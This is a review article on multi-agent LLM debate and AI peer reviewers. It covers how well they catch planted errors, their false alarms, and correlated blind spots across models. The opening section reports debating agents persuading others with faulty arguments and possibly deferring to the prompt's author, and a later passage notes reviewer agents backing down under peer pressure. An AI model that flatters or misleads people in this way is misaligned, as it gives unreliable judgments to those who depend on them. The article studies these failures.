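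An earlier study of such debates, *Selective agreement, not sycophancy* (Cau and Pansanella, 2025), argues that agents converge through structured, lopsided persuasion. Agents accepted views that favoured the statement more readily than views that opposed it, whereas blind conformity would have led them to accept every view they met. They also often produced faulty arguments, which helped to change other agents' minds.

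This is good evidence that the models don't indiscriminately agree with whoever spoke last. It is weaker evidence against sycophancy more broadly, because a model that favours the statement in its prompt may be deferring to whoever wrote it. Whatever the reason, a group of such models can agree on a claim mainly because the prompt stated the claim rather than its denial.

### When is debate worth having?

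Debate improved Llama's accuracy on arithmetic but reduced Qwen's. One Llama agent got 73% of the problems right, a two-round debate 82% and a five-round debate 85%, though the vote reached 89%. One Qwen agent got 81% right, a two-round debate 76% and a five-round debate 67%. Debate should work best on problems like these, where any agent can check an answer by redoing the calculation. But being able to check evidently doesn't help if agents read the others' answers without doing so.

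Giving agents different roles may help debate in some subjects. When Choi's team gave the agents personas such as doctor and psychologist, they scored 84.2% on medical questions in a two-round debate and 82.4% by vote, a difference small enough to be chance. On school mathematics, a similar arrangement scored 80.3% in debate and 93.7% by vote, a difference too large to be chance.

The comparison also favours debate by giving it more computation. Five agents that answer once and then debate for two rounds produce 15 answers, while the vote used only five. A majority vote among 15 independent agents that are each right 70% of the time would be right about 95% of the time. Fifteen copies of one model would gain much less from voting because they share faults, but the five copies in a debate share faults too.

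The case for debate is stronger when answers can't be settled by majority vote, as with five different summaries of a news article. Even on summaries, Choi's team found that the best one's score for word overlap with a human-written summary hardly changed, from 0.276 for the best single agent to 0.283 after three rounds of debate. Removing one false statement from a summary might barely affect this score, so the result leaves open whether agents can improve each other's work by pointing out specific errors.

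## How well does a single AI reviewer find the errors in a paper?

Agents can improve one another's work by criticising it only if they find its errors. Much of the evidence on this comes from AI reviewers, which are models or agents asked to criticise or score a research paper. Some conferences already use them on a large scale. AAAI-26, an AI conference, added one clearly labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of the 22,977 papers it sent for full review. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, call this the largest deployment so far, citing Biswas and colleagues (2026).

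### Four ways to measure a reviewer

Studies of AI reviewers often seem to contradict one another because they measure different things. Suppose a paper contains ten mistakes. A reviewer recommends rejecting it and makes five criticisms, four of which identify real mistakes.

- *Agreement with human judgements* is how often the reviewer's score or recommendation matches that of human reviewers or editors. It is cheap to measure where conferences publish their decisions. But the reviewer in the example would get full marks if the editor also rejected the paper, even if the editor just found it dull.
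- *Readers' preference* is how often authors, editors or other judges like the review better than a different one. Readers can tell whether a review is clear and useful, but they can't mark it down for missing six mistakes that they haven't noticed either.
- *Expert checks* have specialists go through the criticisms one at a time. The reviewer would score 80% for correctness, which tells the author how far to trust each criticism. However, a reviewer that made a single safe criticism would score 100%.
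- *The share of known errors found* would be 40%. This shows directly what a reviewer misses, but it requires a list of the paper's errors. Researchers therefore usually plant the errors themselves (error injection), and the result may not hold for other kinds of error. A reviewer that objected to every sentence would also score 100%, so researchers need to count false alarms as well.

### Agreement with human judgements

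Human decisions are an unreliable standard for judging AI reviewers. In 2014 and 2021, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees independently review about a tenth of its submissions. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) points out that each time, one committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. An AI reviewer that copied one committee perfectly would look mediocre when compared with the other.

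A model can also agree with human decisions without finding any errors. In *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026), GPT-4o scored papers from two 2024 finance and economics meetings. Papers that scored one standard deviation higher were 44% more likely to appear in a top-three finance journal within two years. GPT-4o's ratings of correctness and exposition helped predict this, while its ratings of originality and significance added nothing. The scores could be predictive partly because GPT-4o recognises careful, well-written papers.

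Models also differ greatly in how harsh they are. Torres (2026), in *No. 032* of the newsletter *The Hallway Track*, summarises a study in which four models reviewed 200 papers that *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell* had already published. One model recommended major revision or rejection for 17.5% of the papers and another for 100%. The average across the four models was 75.6%. If every model reviewed every paper, the other two averaged about 92%, so most of the gap comes from one lenient model. The harshest model's recommendations don't help editors decide which papers need more work, because it recommended major revision or rejection for all of them.

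*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured agreement on a different kind of judgement, which of two AI safety research proposals is better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals where one researcher was strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other.

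The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researcher's favourite 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Baig's team estimate that other experienced researchers would do so 77% of the time, based on scores drawn from researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the first one. On the 50 pairs where a single other researcher had scored both proposals, the two researchers agreed 83% of the time.

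Two biases limited the models' accuracy. Swapping the order of the proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also paid too much attention to whether a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy on pairs written for the same question rose by 17 percentage points, but there were only 18 such pairs.

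Baig and colleagues found that no other model did clearly better than chance, and the lowest scored about 41%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the strongest models on general tests of agents. With only 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the models are hard to rank.

The 77% figure applies only to pairs that Baig and colleagues selected for being clear-cut. Before discussion and selection, researchers agreed with one another 53% of the time. A model can also agree with researchers and still be wrong about which research will work. *TasteVal* (2026) instead scores both models and experts by the results of their experiments. Its expert baseline is the best of at least two human attempts at each task.

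### Which reviews do readers prefer?

Two comparisons at medical journals gave different but compatible results. King and Worthington cite a study of 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. They also cite a study of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, in which two editors, without knowing which reviews were which, rated those by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini higher than the human ones on five of seven criteria. The first study compared what the reviews contained and the second compared how editors rated them, and a review can be clear, polite and well organised while raising fewer points.

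King and Worthington tested AI against unusually good human reviews. These came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays academics to comment on colleagues' drafts before journal submission. Of 74 authors surveyed, 88% rated the quality of the review they received as high or very high. The study used all 124 eligible drafts, with 134 human reviews.

Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each draft twice, once with only the draft and the guidelines that the human reviewers had followed, and once with a specially written prompt and web access. With web access, it made an average of 12.4 searches per review. GPT-5.5, from a different company, was the main judge. It first selected the topics relevant to each draft, leaving out figures, for example, if the draft had none. It then compared the two reviews overall and on those topics.

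The AI reviews did much better than the human reviews on every criterion. They cited no fabricated sources, and their rate of incorrect claims was about a third of the human rate.

The AI judge's preference for the AI reviews is unlikely to come entirely from a bias toward AI writing. King and Worthington tested for this bias by rewriting the human reviews in the AI's style. They also had former editors of major journals judge a sample of the pairs without knowing which review was which, and the editors preferred the AI reviews too.

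The design may still favour thoroughness over judgement. A human reviewer who spent two pages on a paper's one fatal flaw would lose on most other topics. GPT-5.5 also made its overall ranking from the reviews alone, so a false criticism that sounded serious could count in a review's favour. The separate check of each claim against the manuscript partly makes up for this. But no one had a list of the drafts' errors, so the study can't show how many either kind of reviewer missed. King and Worthington also didn't measure whether the reviews led to better papers.

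### Experts check each criticism

Kim and colleagues asked specialists to assess individual criticisms instead of whole reviews. They used 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals whose original reviews were public, along with the manuscripts the reviewers had read. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro each reviewed the same manuscripts. The models could open supplementary files and code, and could search the web except for the publisher's site. Each could make at most five criticisms.

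Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms by people and models. They decided whether each criticism was correct and clearly stated. If it was, they scored its significance from 0 to 2. If they found it at least marginally significant, they then decided whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. They also named the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

| Reviewer | Correct | Significance (0–2) | Enough evidence | Top marks on all three |
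|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Worst human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

The models made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewer, but their correct ones tended to be more significant. GPT-5.2 had the largest share of criticisms with top marks on all three measures. The other two models' shares were not statistically different from the best human's.

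The limit of five criticisms probably helped the models on these percentages, because it let them leave out minor criticisms, though Kim and colleagues regard it as a handicap. Human reviews contained 8.8 criticisms on average, and AI reviews 4.2. In total, criticisms by the best human reviewers received top marks 544 times and those by GPT-5.2 259 times, so an author would have got about twice as many first-rate criticisms from the best human reviewer.

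Raising the limit on criticisms might close this gap. In a benchmark that Kim's team built from the study, the newer GPT-5.4 matched 27% of the best human criticisms when it could make five and 42% when it could make fifteen. An AI judge found no loss of quality. But the judge seems lenient, since it gave top marks to 89% of GPT-5.2's criticisms, while the scientists in the main study gave top marks to 60%.

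The scientists' ratings are also uncertain. Two scientists rating the same criticism disagreed 14% of the time about whether it was correct and 40% of the time about its significance. The scientists knew which reviews were by AI, because a survey asked them to compare each AI reviewer with the humans.

### What the models missed, and what they got wrong

A single model made about 27% of the criticisms that a given human reviewer made, similar to the 26% that a second human reviewer made. Models commented on the same part of the paper for 64% of a human's criticisms, compared with 44% for a second human, but often without raising the same problem.

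The models did better on the human criticisms that had received top marks. One model made 36% of them, but about 41% were missing from all three models' reviews. Each review had at most five criticisms, so the models may have detected some of these problems and left them out.

The scientists' comments help explain the models' incorrect or unhelpful criticisms. The most common problem, raised in 54 comments, was that the models lacked knowledge of the field's norms. For example, one of GPT-5.2's criticisms was that a particle physics paper didn't document its analysis well enough for outsiders to reproduce it. The expert replied that CERN, the laboratory where the experiment ran, keeps this information internal and that authors aren't expected to publish it. In another 46 comments, the scientists described the models' demands as too harsh or outside the paper's scope.

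In 37 comments, the scientists said a model had reported something missing that was in the paper. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 criticised a study of air pollution in China for ignoring a known bias in climate models, but the paper had an equation and seven lines of text about correcting it. Kim and colleagues suggest that the models lose such details when they have to summarise long papers and supplementary files to save space.

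The scientists also praised the models for doing tedious work, such as checking statistical assumptions and reading computer code. GPT-5.2 found that one paper's code allowed two versions of the paper's central equation, and that the paper didn't make clear which one the researchers had used. The expert who rated this criticism said they rarely looked at code because it took too long.

These results conflict with King and Worthington's on how often AI reviewers are wrong. In Kim's study, the best human reviewers made incorrect criticisms 7.7% of the time and GPT-5.2 did so 13.8% of the time, while King and Worthington found that AI made incorrect claims much less often than people. Claude Opus 4.8 is newer than any of Kim's three models and may be more accurate. The studies also checked claims differently. King and Worthington compared them with the manuscript, which would expose the mistake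 about air pollution but not the one about CERN, because recognising that one takes knowledge of the field. Their method could therefore miss the models' most common weakness.

### Planting errors in astrophysics and machine-learning papers

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers. All of the papers were too recent for the models to have seen them in training. The errors were of four types, each at three levels of severity:

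- *Citations:* from slightly misquoting a value in another paper to reversing that paper's conclusion.
- *Numbers:* from a small mismatch between the abstract and the main text to percentages that add up to more than 100.
- *Mathematics:* from a wrong sign on a minor term to an equation whose units make no sense.
- *General:* from a typo to an abstract that contradicts the rest of the paper.

An LLM planted the errors, and a program checked each change. Zubeldia's team made three copies of each paper with four errors per copy, one of each type, to avoid filling a single copy with mistakes. They left a fourth copy unchanged to measure false alarms. Three models from different companies then decided by majority vote whether each review had identified each error.

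The reviewers received either a one-sentence request for a referee report or a 978-line prompt with detailed instructions for checking each type of error. Claude Code, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.7, can write and run programs. Skepthical, which Zubeldia and colleagues built, uses several models and has separate agents for the four types of error. The table shows the share of errors found in the astrophysics papers, and its last column shows the overall share for the machine-learning papers.

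| Reviewer | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All | All (machine learning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, short prompt | 22% | 80% | 74% | 67% | 61% | 64% |
| GPT-5.5, long prompt | 18% | 80% | 76% | 73% | 61% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, short prompt | 9% | 56% | 33% | 49% | 37% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, long prompt | 21% | 79% | 55% | 58% | 53% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, short prompt | 4% | 13% | 2% | 27% | 12% | 11% |
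| Gemini 3.1 Pro, long prompt | 11% | 58% | 45% | 36% | 37% | 51% |
| Claude Code, long prompt | 27% | 91% | 71% | 56% | 61% | 73% |
| Skepthical | 47% | 80% | 74% | 82% | 71% | 77% |

With the short prompt, results differed by about 50 percentage points depending on the model. The long prompt helped the weaker models most. Claude Code used its tools only with the long prompt, writing and running 21 longer programs to check the astrophysics papers. With the short prompt, it found just 29% of the errors.

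In astrophysics, citation errors were the hardest to find, because a reviewer often has to read the cited paper to notice them. Skepthical, which had to download cited papers, found far more of these errors than Claude Code, which could download them but never did. In machine learning, three reviewers that did not have to read the cited papers did at least as well as Skepthical on citations. More of the planted citation errors in that field, such as a famous method credited to the wrong paper, could be detected from general knowledge, and the models' knowledge of that literature also seems to be better.

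These differences affect how much an author should conclude when a reviewer finds nothing wrong. Suppose a paper has a 50% chance of containing a citation error and a 50% chance of containing a numerical one, and that the reviewer never raises a false alarm. GPT-5.5 with the long prompt found 18% of the citation errors in astrophysics, so if it reports none in a paper, the chance that the paper contains one falls only to 45%. It found 80% of the numerical errors, so if it reports none of those, the chance of one falls to 17%.

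Skepthical's agents look for the same four types of error that the benchmark tests, so its lead calls for some caution. But its designers froze Skepthical before the astrophysics papers appeared, so they couldn't have tuned it to those papers. Another reason for caution is that a shorter version of the long prompt raised GPT-5.5 to 69% in astrophysics, which is statistically indistinguishable from Skepthical's score.

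More severe errors were easier to find, but the strongest systems still found 57% to 73% of the subtle ones. Some of the errors they missed hardly matter. A referee may see a typo and not bother to report it, which the benchmark would count as a failure.

### Missing information and the human baseline

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers by changing or removing text. The best system, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, found 71 of them, missing about three per paper. The worst, a commercial service called Reviewer3, found 30. Seven of the errors were missed by every system, and all seven were deletions, which suggests that missing text can be harder to notice than wrong text.

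In one case, Litvak removed a paper's statements about preregistration (publishing a study's plan in advance) and about having reported all its measures. Without them, readers can't rule out that the researchers tried many measures and reported only those that worked. None of the AI systems' reviews mentioned the omission. AI reviewers can also report gaps that don't exist, as the scientists in Kim's study complained.

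Claude Opus 4.8, whose reviews did well in King and Worthington's study, found 52 of Litvak's errors with its reasoning turned on. The two studies used different prompts and subjects, so the model may have found a larger or smaller share of the errors in King and Worthington's drafts. But a model can evidently write reviews that editors prefer to good human ones and still miss many errors.

The percentages in such tests depend on which errors researchers choose to plant. Litvak's first set was so easy that the models found nearly all the errors, and Litvak made later sets harder. LLMs also helped create the errors in both studies, and a mistake that one model generates may be one that other models already check for. Torres describes a study in which researchers planted one field-specific flaw in each of a set of *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell* papers. The four models tested found between 17.0%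 and 60.5% of the flaws.

Neither Litvak nor Zubeldia's team gave the altered papers to human reviewers. The best available comparison is an experiment at a major machine-learning conference, cited in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026), in which only one of 79 human reviews identified an inserted flaw. Liu and Shah report in *ReviewerGPT?* (2023) that even GPT-4, an early model, did better in a small test, finding the errors in 7 of 13 short papers. Conference reviewers are often short of time, so a paid expert asked to look for errors would probably do better than they did.

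### False alarms

Zubeldia and colleagues used the unchanged copies to measure how often reviewers complained about something that wasn't wrong. In astrophysics, under 9% of complaints were clearly false for every system except two small open-weight models. In machine learning, the rate was 11.5% to 22.7% for the three single models with the long prompt, and under 10% for most other systems. Skepthical's rates were 2.8% and 4.0%.

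Complaints about mathematics were the least reliable. Among the stronger systems, 30% of these complaints were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, and they made up half of all false alarms. Only 3% of general complaints were false.

The true rates are probably higher. Another model discarded vague or debatable complaints before the check, and complaints that the judges found ambiguous didn't count as false. For mathematics, the check used Skepthical's own module, which had presumably already approved the same complaints. The scientists in Kim's study, who judged criticisms of every kind, found 14% to 18% of the models' criticisms incorrect or unclear.

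Even a low rate of false criticisms can mean a lot of work for authors if a reviewer makes many comments. In Litvak's test, GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers and found 71 planted errors. The papers already had other flaws, so many of the remaining comments may have been right, but Litvak did not check them. If a tenth of the 512 comments were wrong, each paper's authors would have about five false criticisms to answer.

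## Do several AI reviewers catch more errors, or make the same ones?

In the tests with planted errors, even the best AI reviewers missed 20% to 30% of the errors. A second reviewer helps only if it catches errors that the first one missed, and it also adds false alarms of its own.

### What a second reviewer adds

As an invented example, suppose papers report 100 findings, of which 30 are wrong, and a reviewer flags 60% of the wrong findings and 15% of the right ones. On average it flags 18 wrong findings and 10.5 right ones, which leaves 12 wrong and 59.5 right. So 83% of the unflagged findings are right, compared with 70% of all 100.

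A second reviewer with the same rates then reads all 100 findings. The table counts the findings that neither reviewer flags.

| Second reviewer | Wrong, unflagged | Right, unflagged | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 59.5 | 83% |
| Independent of the first | 4.8 | 50.6 | 91% |
| Repeats the first | 12 | 59.5 | 83% |
| Has the same blind spot | 10.2 | 50.6 | 83% |

In the last row, neither reviewer can see 10 of the 30 errors, and each has a 90% chance of catching any of the other 20. Each still catches 60% overall, but the second catches an average of only 1.8, or 15%, of the 12 errors that the first missed. It flags right findings at the same rate, so the share of unflagged findings that are right doesn't improve. The second reviewer also wrongly flags about nine more right findings, and each mistaken criticism needs an answer, which makes this reviewer worse than an exact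 copy of the first.

When both reviewers flag a finding, their agreement is also stronger evidence of an error if they are independent. In that case 87% of the flagged findings are wrong, compared with 63% if the second reviewer repeats the first.

### Nine judges from seven families

In the best-known measurement of this overlap, Kohli found that a panel of nine AI judges was equivalent to about two independent votes. The judges came from seven model families, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. In the main test, they read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people on each pair.

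Individual judges were right 64% to 72% of the time. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, barely more than the best single judge (71.8%). Kohli calculates that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. The panel was unanimous on 319 pairs, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong, compared with an expected rate of about 0.02% for independent judges.

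Choosing judges from different model families helped little. The average correlation between two judges' errors was about 0.44 when they came from the same family and 0.39 when they didn't. The pair with the most correlated errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.60), came from different families. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the effective number of votes fell from 2.18 to 1.93. It also fell, to 1.94, when all nine judges reasoned step by step.

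Some of this overlap comes from the task, because many of the sentence pairs are ambiguous and judges that share a defensible minority reading count as sharing an error. Kohli estimates that ten people drawn at random from the annotators would be worth only 4.0 to 5.8 votes, even assuming they answered independently. To judge the panel fairly, we should therefore compare it with about five votes, not nine. But ambiguity can't explain all of the overlap, because the panel was still worth about two votes on 1,000 comparisons with definite answers.

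Judging sentence pairs is also very different from reviewing a paper, where reviewers must come up with the criticisms themselves. It is closer to grading AI reviewers, which researchers also use models to do. In the benchmark by Zubeldia and colleagues, the three models that graded the reviews all agreed 93.5% of the time in the first round. The judges were consistent, but they were compared with a human annotator on only one paper. Their task was easier than Kohli's because they knew which error to look for, so their shared mistakes are probably rarer.

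### Do models find the same errors in papers?

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of open-source models, tested 11 models as referees on 200 papers with 717 known issues. GPT-6 Astra did best, finding every known issue in 92 papers, while no other model did so in more than 49. Together, the 11 models found 645 issues, or 90%, so pooling reviews from different models catches more issues than relying on one.

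However, all 11 models missed the other 72 issues, far more than independent reviewers would. Their misses overlapped most on overclaims, passages that claim more than the paper's mathematics supports. The average model found 35% of these. At that rate, 11 independent models would together miss only about one of the 131 overclaims, but these models missed 21.

The pooled figure also leaves out the work of reading 11 reviews. It counts only the known issues that models found, not the false alarms among their other criticisms. When a model found an issue, it described the details correctly, including the severity, only 41% to 56% of the time, so an editor combining the reviews would often have to decide which description was correct.

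The study of *Nature*-family papers by Kim and colleagues also found more overlap between the criticisms of two AI reviewers (21.0%) than between those of two human reviewers (3.1%). But each model could make only five criticisms, which may have led them to focus on the same prominent problems.

A second human reviewer made about 26% of the first one's criticisms, so these figures probably count pairs of criticisms, one from each review. Counting pairs makes longer reviews look less alike. One shared criticism is 1 of 16 pairs when each reviewer makes four criticisms, but 1 of 81 when each makes nine. The human reviews contained about twice as many criticisms as the AI ones, so the real difference in overlap is probably closer to threefold than sevenfold.

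Deciding whether two criticisms make the same point also takes judgement. In *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026), a study of conference reviews, two models' estimates of overlap for the same set of reviews differed by 5.5 percentage points on average. That difference is too small to explain the gap Kim's team found.

No human reviewer had raised about 26% of the AI criticisms in Kim's study. If a paper already has an AI review, a human reviewer would therefore probably add more variety than another AI reviewer, and an AI reviewer would add some new criticisms to an all-human panel.

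Nearly all models miss some of the same errors. *When Figures Disagree with Text* (2026) collected 1,445 reviews that six models wrote of 31 papers, each with a flaw such as a figure that contradicted the text. According to a model applying a scoring guide, Claude Sonnet 4.6 diagnosed the flaw in 15.3% of its reviews, and the other five models did so in 0.83% of theirs. But those five mentioned the flawed element in 55.4% of their reviews. An editor who saw several reviews discussing the same figure might reasonably assume that someone had checked it.

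### Different scores, similar gaps

Models can disagree about a paper's score and still miss the same problems. Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for research led by AI agents, had three models score the submissions. A blog post, *can ai replace human paper reviewers*, analyses 751 AI reviews that appear to come from this conference. The three reviewers disagreed widely on almost half the papers. Yet all 751 reviews gave the highest confidence rating, so an editor could not use the ratings to decide which reviewer to trust.

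The post warns that when an editor averages the three scores, the most generous model outweighs the other two. But a model that gave every paper two extra points would raise all the averages equally, so more papers would pass a fixed threshold but the ranking wouldn't change. The model would have too much influence on the ranking only if its scores also varied more from paper to paper than the other models' scores did.

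A related analysis, *Research Analysis*, lists problems that human reviewers raised and AI reviewers did not. They include benchmarks that don't measure what they are meant to, and data leakage, in which a model has already seen the test data. The analysis has no verified list of errors to check against, so it can't show who was right. But it is consistent with the overlap in the other studies, and suggests that a wide spread of scores is poor evidence of independence.

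### When reviewers read each other's reviews

So far, the models have reviewed papers separately, so any errors they had in common came from shared faults. At many conferences, reviewers read one another's reviews before settling on a final score, so they can also copy one another's errors. AgentReview, an early study of this process published by Jin and colleagues in 2024, simulated peer review with LLM agents as the reviewers, the authors and the area chair, who oversees the reviews and recommends a decision. The researchers gave some reviewers traits such as carelessness or malice, and attributed a 37.1% variation in paper decisions to reviewers' biases. Because the researchers prompted these biases, the figure shows how much a biased reviewer can affect a simulated committee, but not how biased AI reviewers normally are.

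In a December 2026 study, Yuxiang Wei and colleagues had eight models from different families review 1,404 papers submitted to six machine-learning conferences, according to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026). Together, the eight reviews missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had identified. The panel agreed with independent human ratings about as well as 2.4 to 3 human reviewers would. When the models read each other's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but didn't become more consistent with human ratings. This closer agreement would give an editor who saw only the final ratings unwarranted extra confidence in them.

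Wei's team also asked nine AI adjudicators for a final verdict on each paper. In one case, all nine read the AI reviews and recommended accepting a paper that the conference had rejected. When they read the original human reviews instead, a majority recommended rejection. The nine unanimously disagreed with the conference on 11.2% of all submissions after reading AI reviews and 5.8% after reading human reviews.

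The difference between these two rates doesn't prove that the AI reviews were worse. The conferences had based their decisions on the human reviews, so those reviews made it easier for the adjudicators to match the decisions. The decisions may also have been wrong, since two human committees often disagree about the same paper.

The unanimity suggests that the adjudicators' decisions were not independent. If nine independent adjudicators each disagreed with the conference 30% of the time, all nine would disagree with it on about one paper in 50,000. Adjudicators that read the same reviews are largely judging those reviews, so their agreement adds little evidence about the paper itself.

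### Five reviews and a verdict

Several systems try to improve AI review by organising a group of reviewers. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system that carries out machine-learning research, writes it up and reviews the result. Its reviewer produces five reviews of a paper, and the model then reads all five and makes a decision as area chair. The researchers tested the reviewer on papers from ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and compared it with the human committees in the 2021 NeurIPS experiment.

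| | AI reviewer (2025 papers) | Human committee |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected papers that it accepted | 52% | 17% |
| Accepted papers that it rejected | 17% | 52% |
| Balanced accuracy | 66% | 66% |

Balanced accuracy averages the share of accepted papers that the reviewer also accepts and the share of rejected papers that it also rejects. Yamada's team conclude that their AI reviewer performs on par with people, but the two reach equal averages with opposite errors. The conference had rejected 56% of the 2025 papers in the test. Out of 100 papers from this set, the AI reviewer would accept about 66, including 29 that the conference had rejected.

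Collecting five reviews can reduce the effect of random differences between them, but not a tendency that all five share, such as leniency, and an area chair that runs on the same model may well share it too. A similar limit applies to the agent swarms that Gusev and Bernal Neira set to work on scientific problems, where a fresh agent reviewed every result. A fresh agent starts without the earlier agent's reasoning, so it is less likely to copy its mistakes, but if it runs on the same model, it still has that model's faults.

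### Arguing over each criticism

Zou, Ansari and colleagues (2026), in *DIAGPaper*, have agents challenge one another's criticisms before anyone else reads them:

1. One agent reads the paper and writes a list of questions to investigate, such as whether the dataset is representative. A separate reviewer agent looks for weaknesses under each question.
2. An author agent checks each proposed weakness against the paper. It labels the weakness fully valid, partially valid or invalid, and rates the evidence for it.
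3. The reviewer can respond, and the two argue for up to three rounds. The system drops weaknesses that end with too little support.
4. The system ranks the remaining weaknesses. It gives the most weight to the kinds that appear more often in area chairs' summaries than in ordinary reviews, based on more than 15,000 conference papers.

The argument removes about 40% to 60% of the proposed weaknesses. This can be useful even if the author agent makes some mistakes. In the invented example, the single reviewer flagged 18 wrong findings and 10.5 right ones, so 63% of its flags were justified. Suppose the author agent clears 80% of the right findings that were flagged, but also 20% of the wrong ones. That removes 42% of the flags, and 87% of those that remain are justified. However, the share of unflagged findings that are right falls from 83% to 81%. A rebuttal step can reduce the number of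 false criticisms authors have to answer, but it can't find an error that every reviewer missed.

Zou and colleagues also count a criticism as "valid" if the paper's text supports it, and the author agent doesn't check whether the paper's scientific claims are true. If a paper misreports its data but does so consistently, the author agent could dismiss a correct criticism by citing the paper. A reviewer agent could also back down when it is right, as models often do under pressure from peers.

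### Specialised roles

*SCHOLARPEER* (Goyal, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) gives agents different information as well as different tasks. A "historian" uses the results of a literature search to describe how the field developed. A "baseline scout" looks for competing methods and datasets that should have been in the comparisons of the paper under review. Other agents then ask sceptical questions about the paper's novelty and technical soundness and try to answer them, and a final agent writes the review.

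Goyal's team tested ScholarPeer on 1,786 ICLR submissions, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge. In one comparison, ScholarPeer competed against a single agent with the same underlying model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the same search tool. The judge preferred ScholarPeer's review overall 70.0% of the time and the single agent's 29.1%. But on technical accuracy, ScholarPeer won 37.2% of comparisons and lost 36.0%. The roles seem to have made the reviews more helpful, especially in assessing a paper's significance, without making them noticeably more accurate.

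The benchmark by Zubeldia and colleagues gives some idea of why roles help in some areas and not in others. Their reviewer, Skepthical, has a module for general errors in which Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro write separate reports, GPT-5.1 merges them, and GPT-5.4 also reads the paper. In astrophysics, this module found somewhat more of the general errors than the best single model, but the difference could be due to chance. In machine learning, the module and the best single model did equally well.

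The citations module, which has to read the cited papers, made a much bigger difference in astrophysics, though not in machine learning. A reviewer that reads a document the others haven't can catch errors they had little chance of noticing, even if it runs on the same model as one of them.

### A referee that trusts its own answer

Extra reviewers can make a field less reliable if they all reject work that disagrees with them. Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, models this mathematically for a question with two possible answers. Some papers adopt an AI's answer. The rest are careful and independent, and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right. Readers rely on a summary that reports the majority answer.

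The same AI also acts as referee. It accepts every paper that agrees with its own answer, but only some of the papers that disagree. When its answer is wrong, it therefore accepts all the wrong papers and rejects some of the correct ones.

For example, suppose 20 of 100 papers adopt the AI's wrong answer. The other 80 are careful, and 80% of them are right. That makes 64 right papers and 36 wrong ones, so without a referee the summary is right. If the referee accepts only half of the papers that disagree with it, 32 right papers and all 36 wrong ones get through, and the summary is wrong.

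In general, let s be the share of papers that adopt the AI's answer, q the chance that a careful paper is right, and r the chance that the referee accepts a paper that disagrees with it. When the AI is wrong, the share of papers that are right and get through is (1 − s)qr. The share that are wrong and get through is s + (1 − s)(1 − q). The summary is right if the first quantity is larger, which simplifies to

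s < 1 − 1/[q(1 + r)]

With q = 0.8 and no screening (r = 1), the summary is right if fewer than 37.5% of papers adopt the AI's answer. With r = 0.5, the limit falls to 16.7%. If r is below 0.25, the summary gives the AI's wrong answer even if no paper adopts it.

Kuhle considers only one referee, but under the same formula, adding a second could make matters worse if both believe the same wrong answer and either can block a paper, even if they decide independently. Suppose each accepts half of the papers that disagree with that answer. If a paper needs approval from both, r falls to 0.25 and the limit falls to zero. If approval from either one is enough, r rises to 0.75 and the limit rises to 28.6%.

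The model uses no data, and it assumes that correct and incorrect papers are equally likely to persuade a referee that disagrees with them. A referee that can check a proof or rerun an analysis should be easier to persuade when the paper is right. Kuhle's remedy is to base summaries on unreviewed preprints, which removes the screening but doesn't help if too many papers have adopted the AI's answer.

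### Reviewers that are misled together

AI reviewers can share a tendency to approve too readily. In AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, 14 models judged feedback on 366 faulty programs written for high-school courses. The models accepted more than 96% of correct feedback but caught less than 25% of incorrect feedback.

A majority vote makes this problem worse. If three independent judges each catch 25% of errors, a majority vote catches only 16%. If one objection is enough to trigger a human check, the three catch 58%, but they raise false alarms on up to 12% of correct items. If the judges always make the same mistakes, both rules catch 25%.

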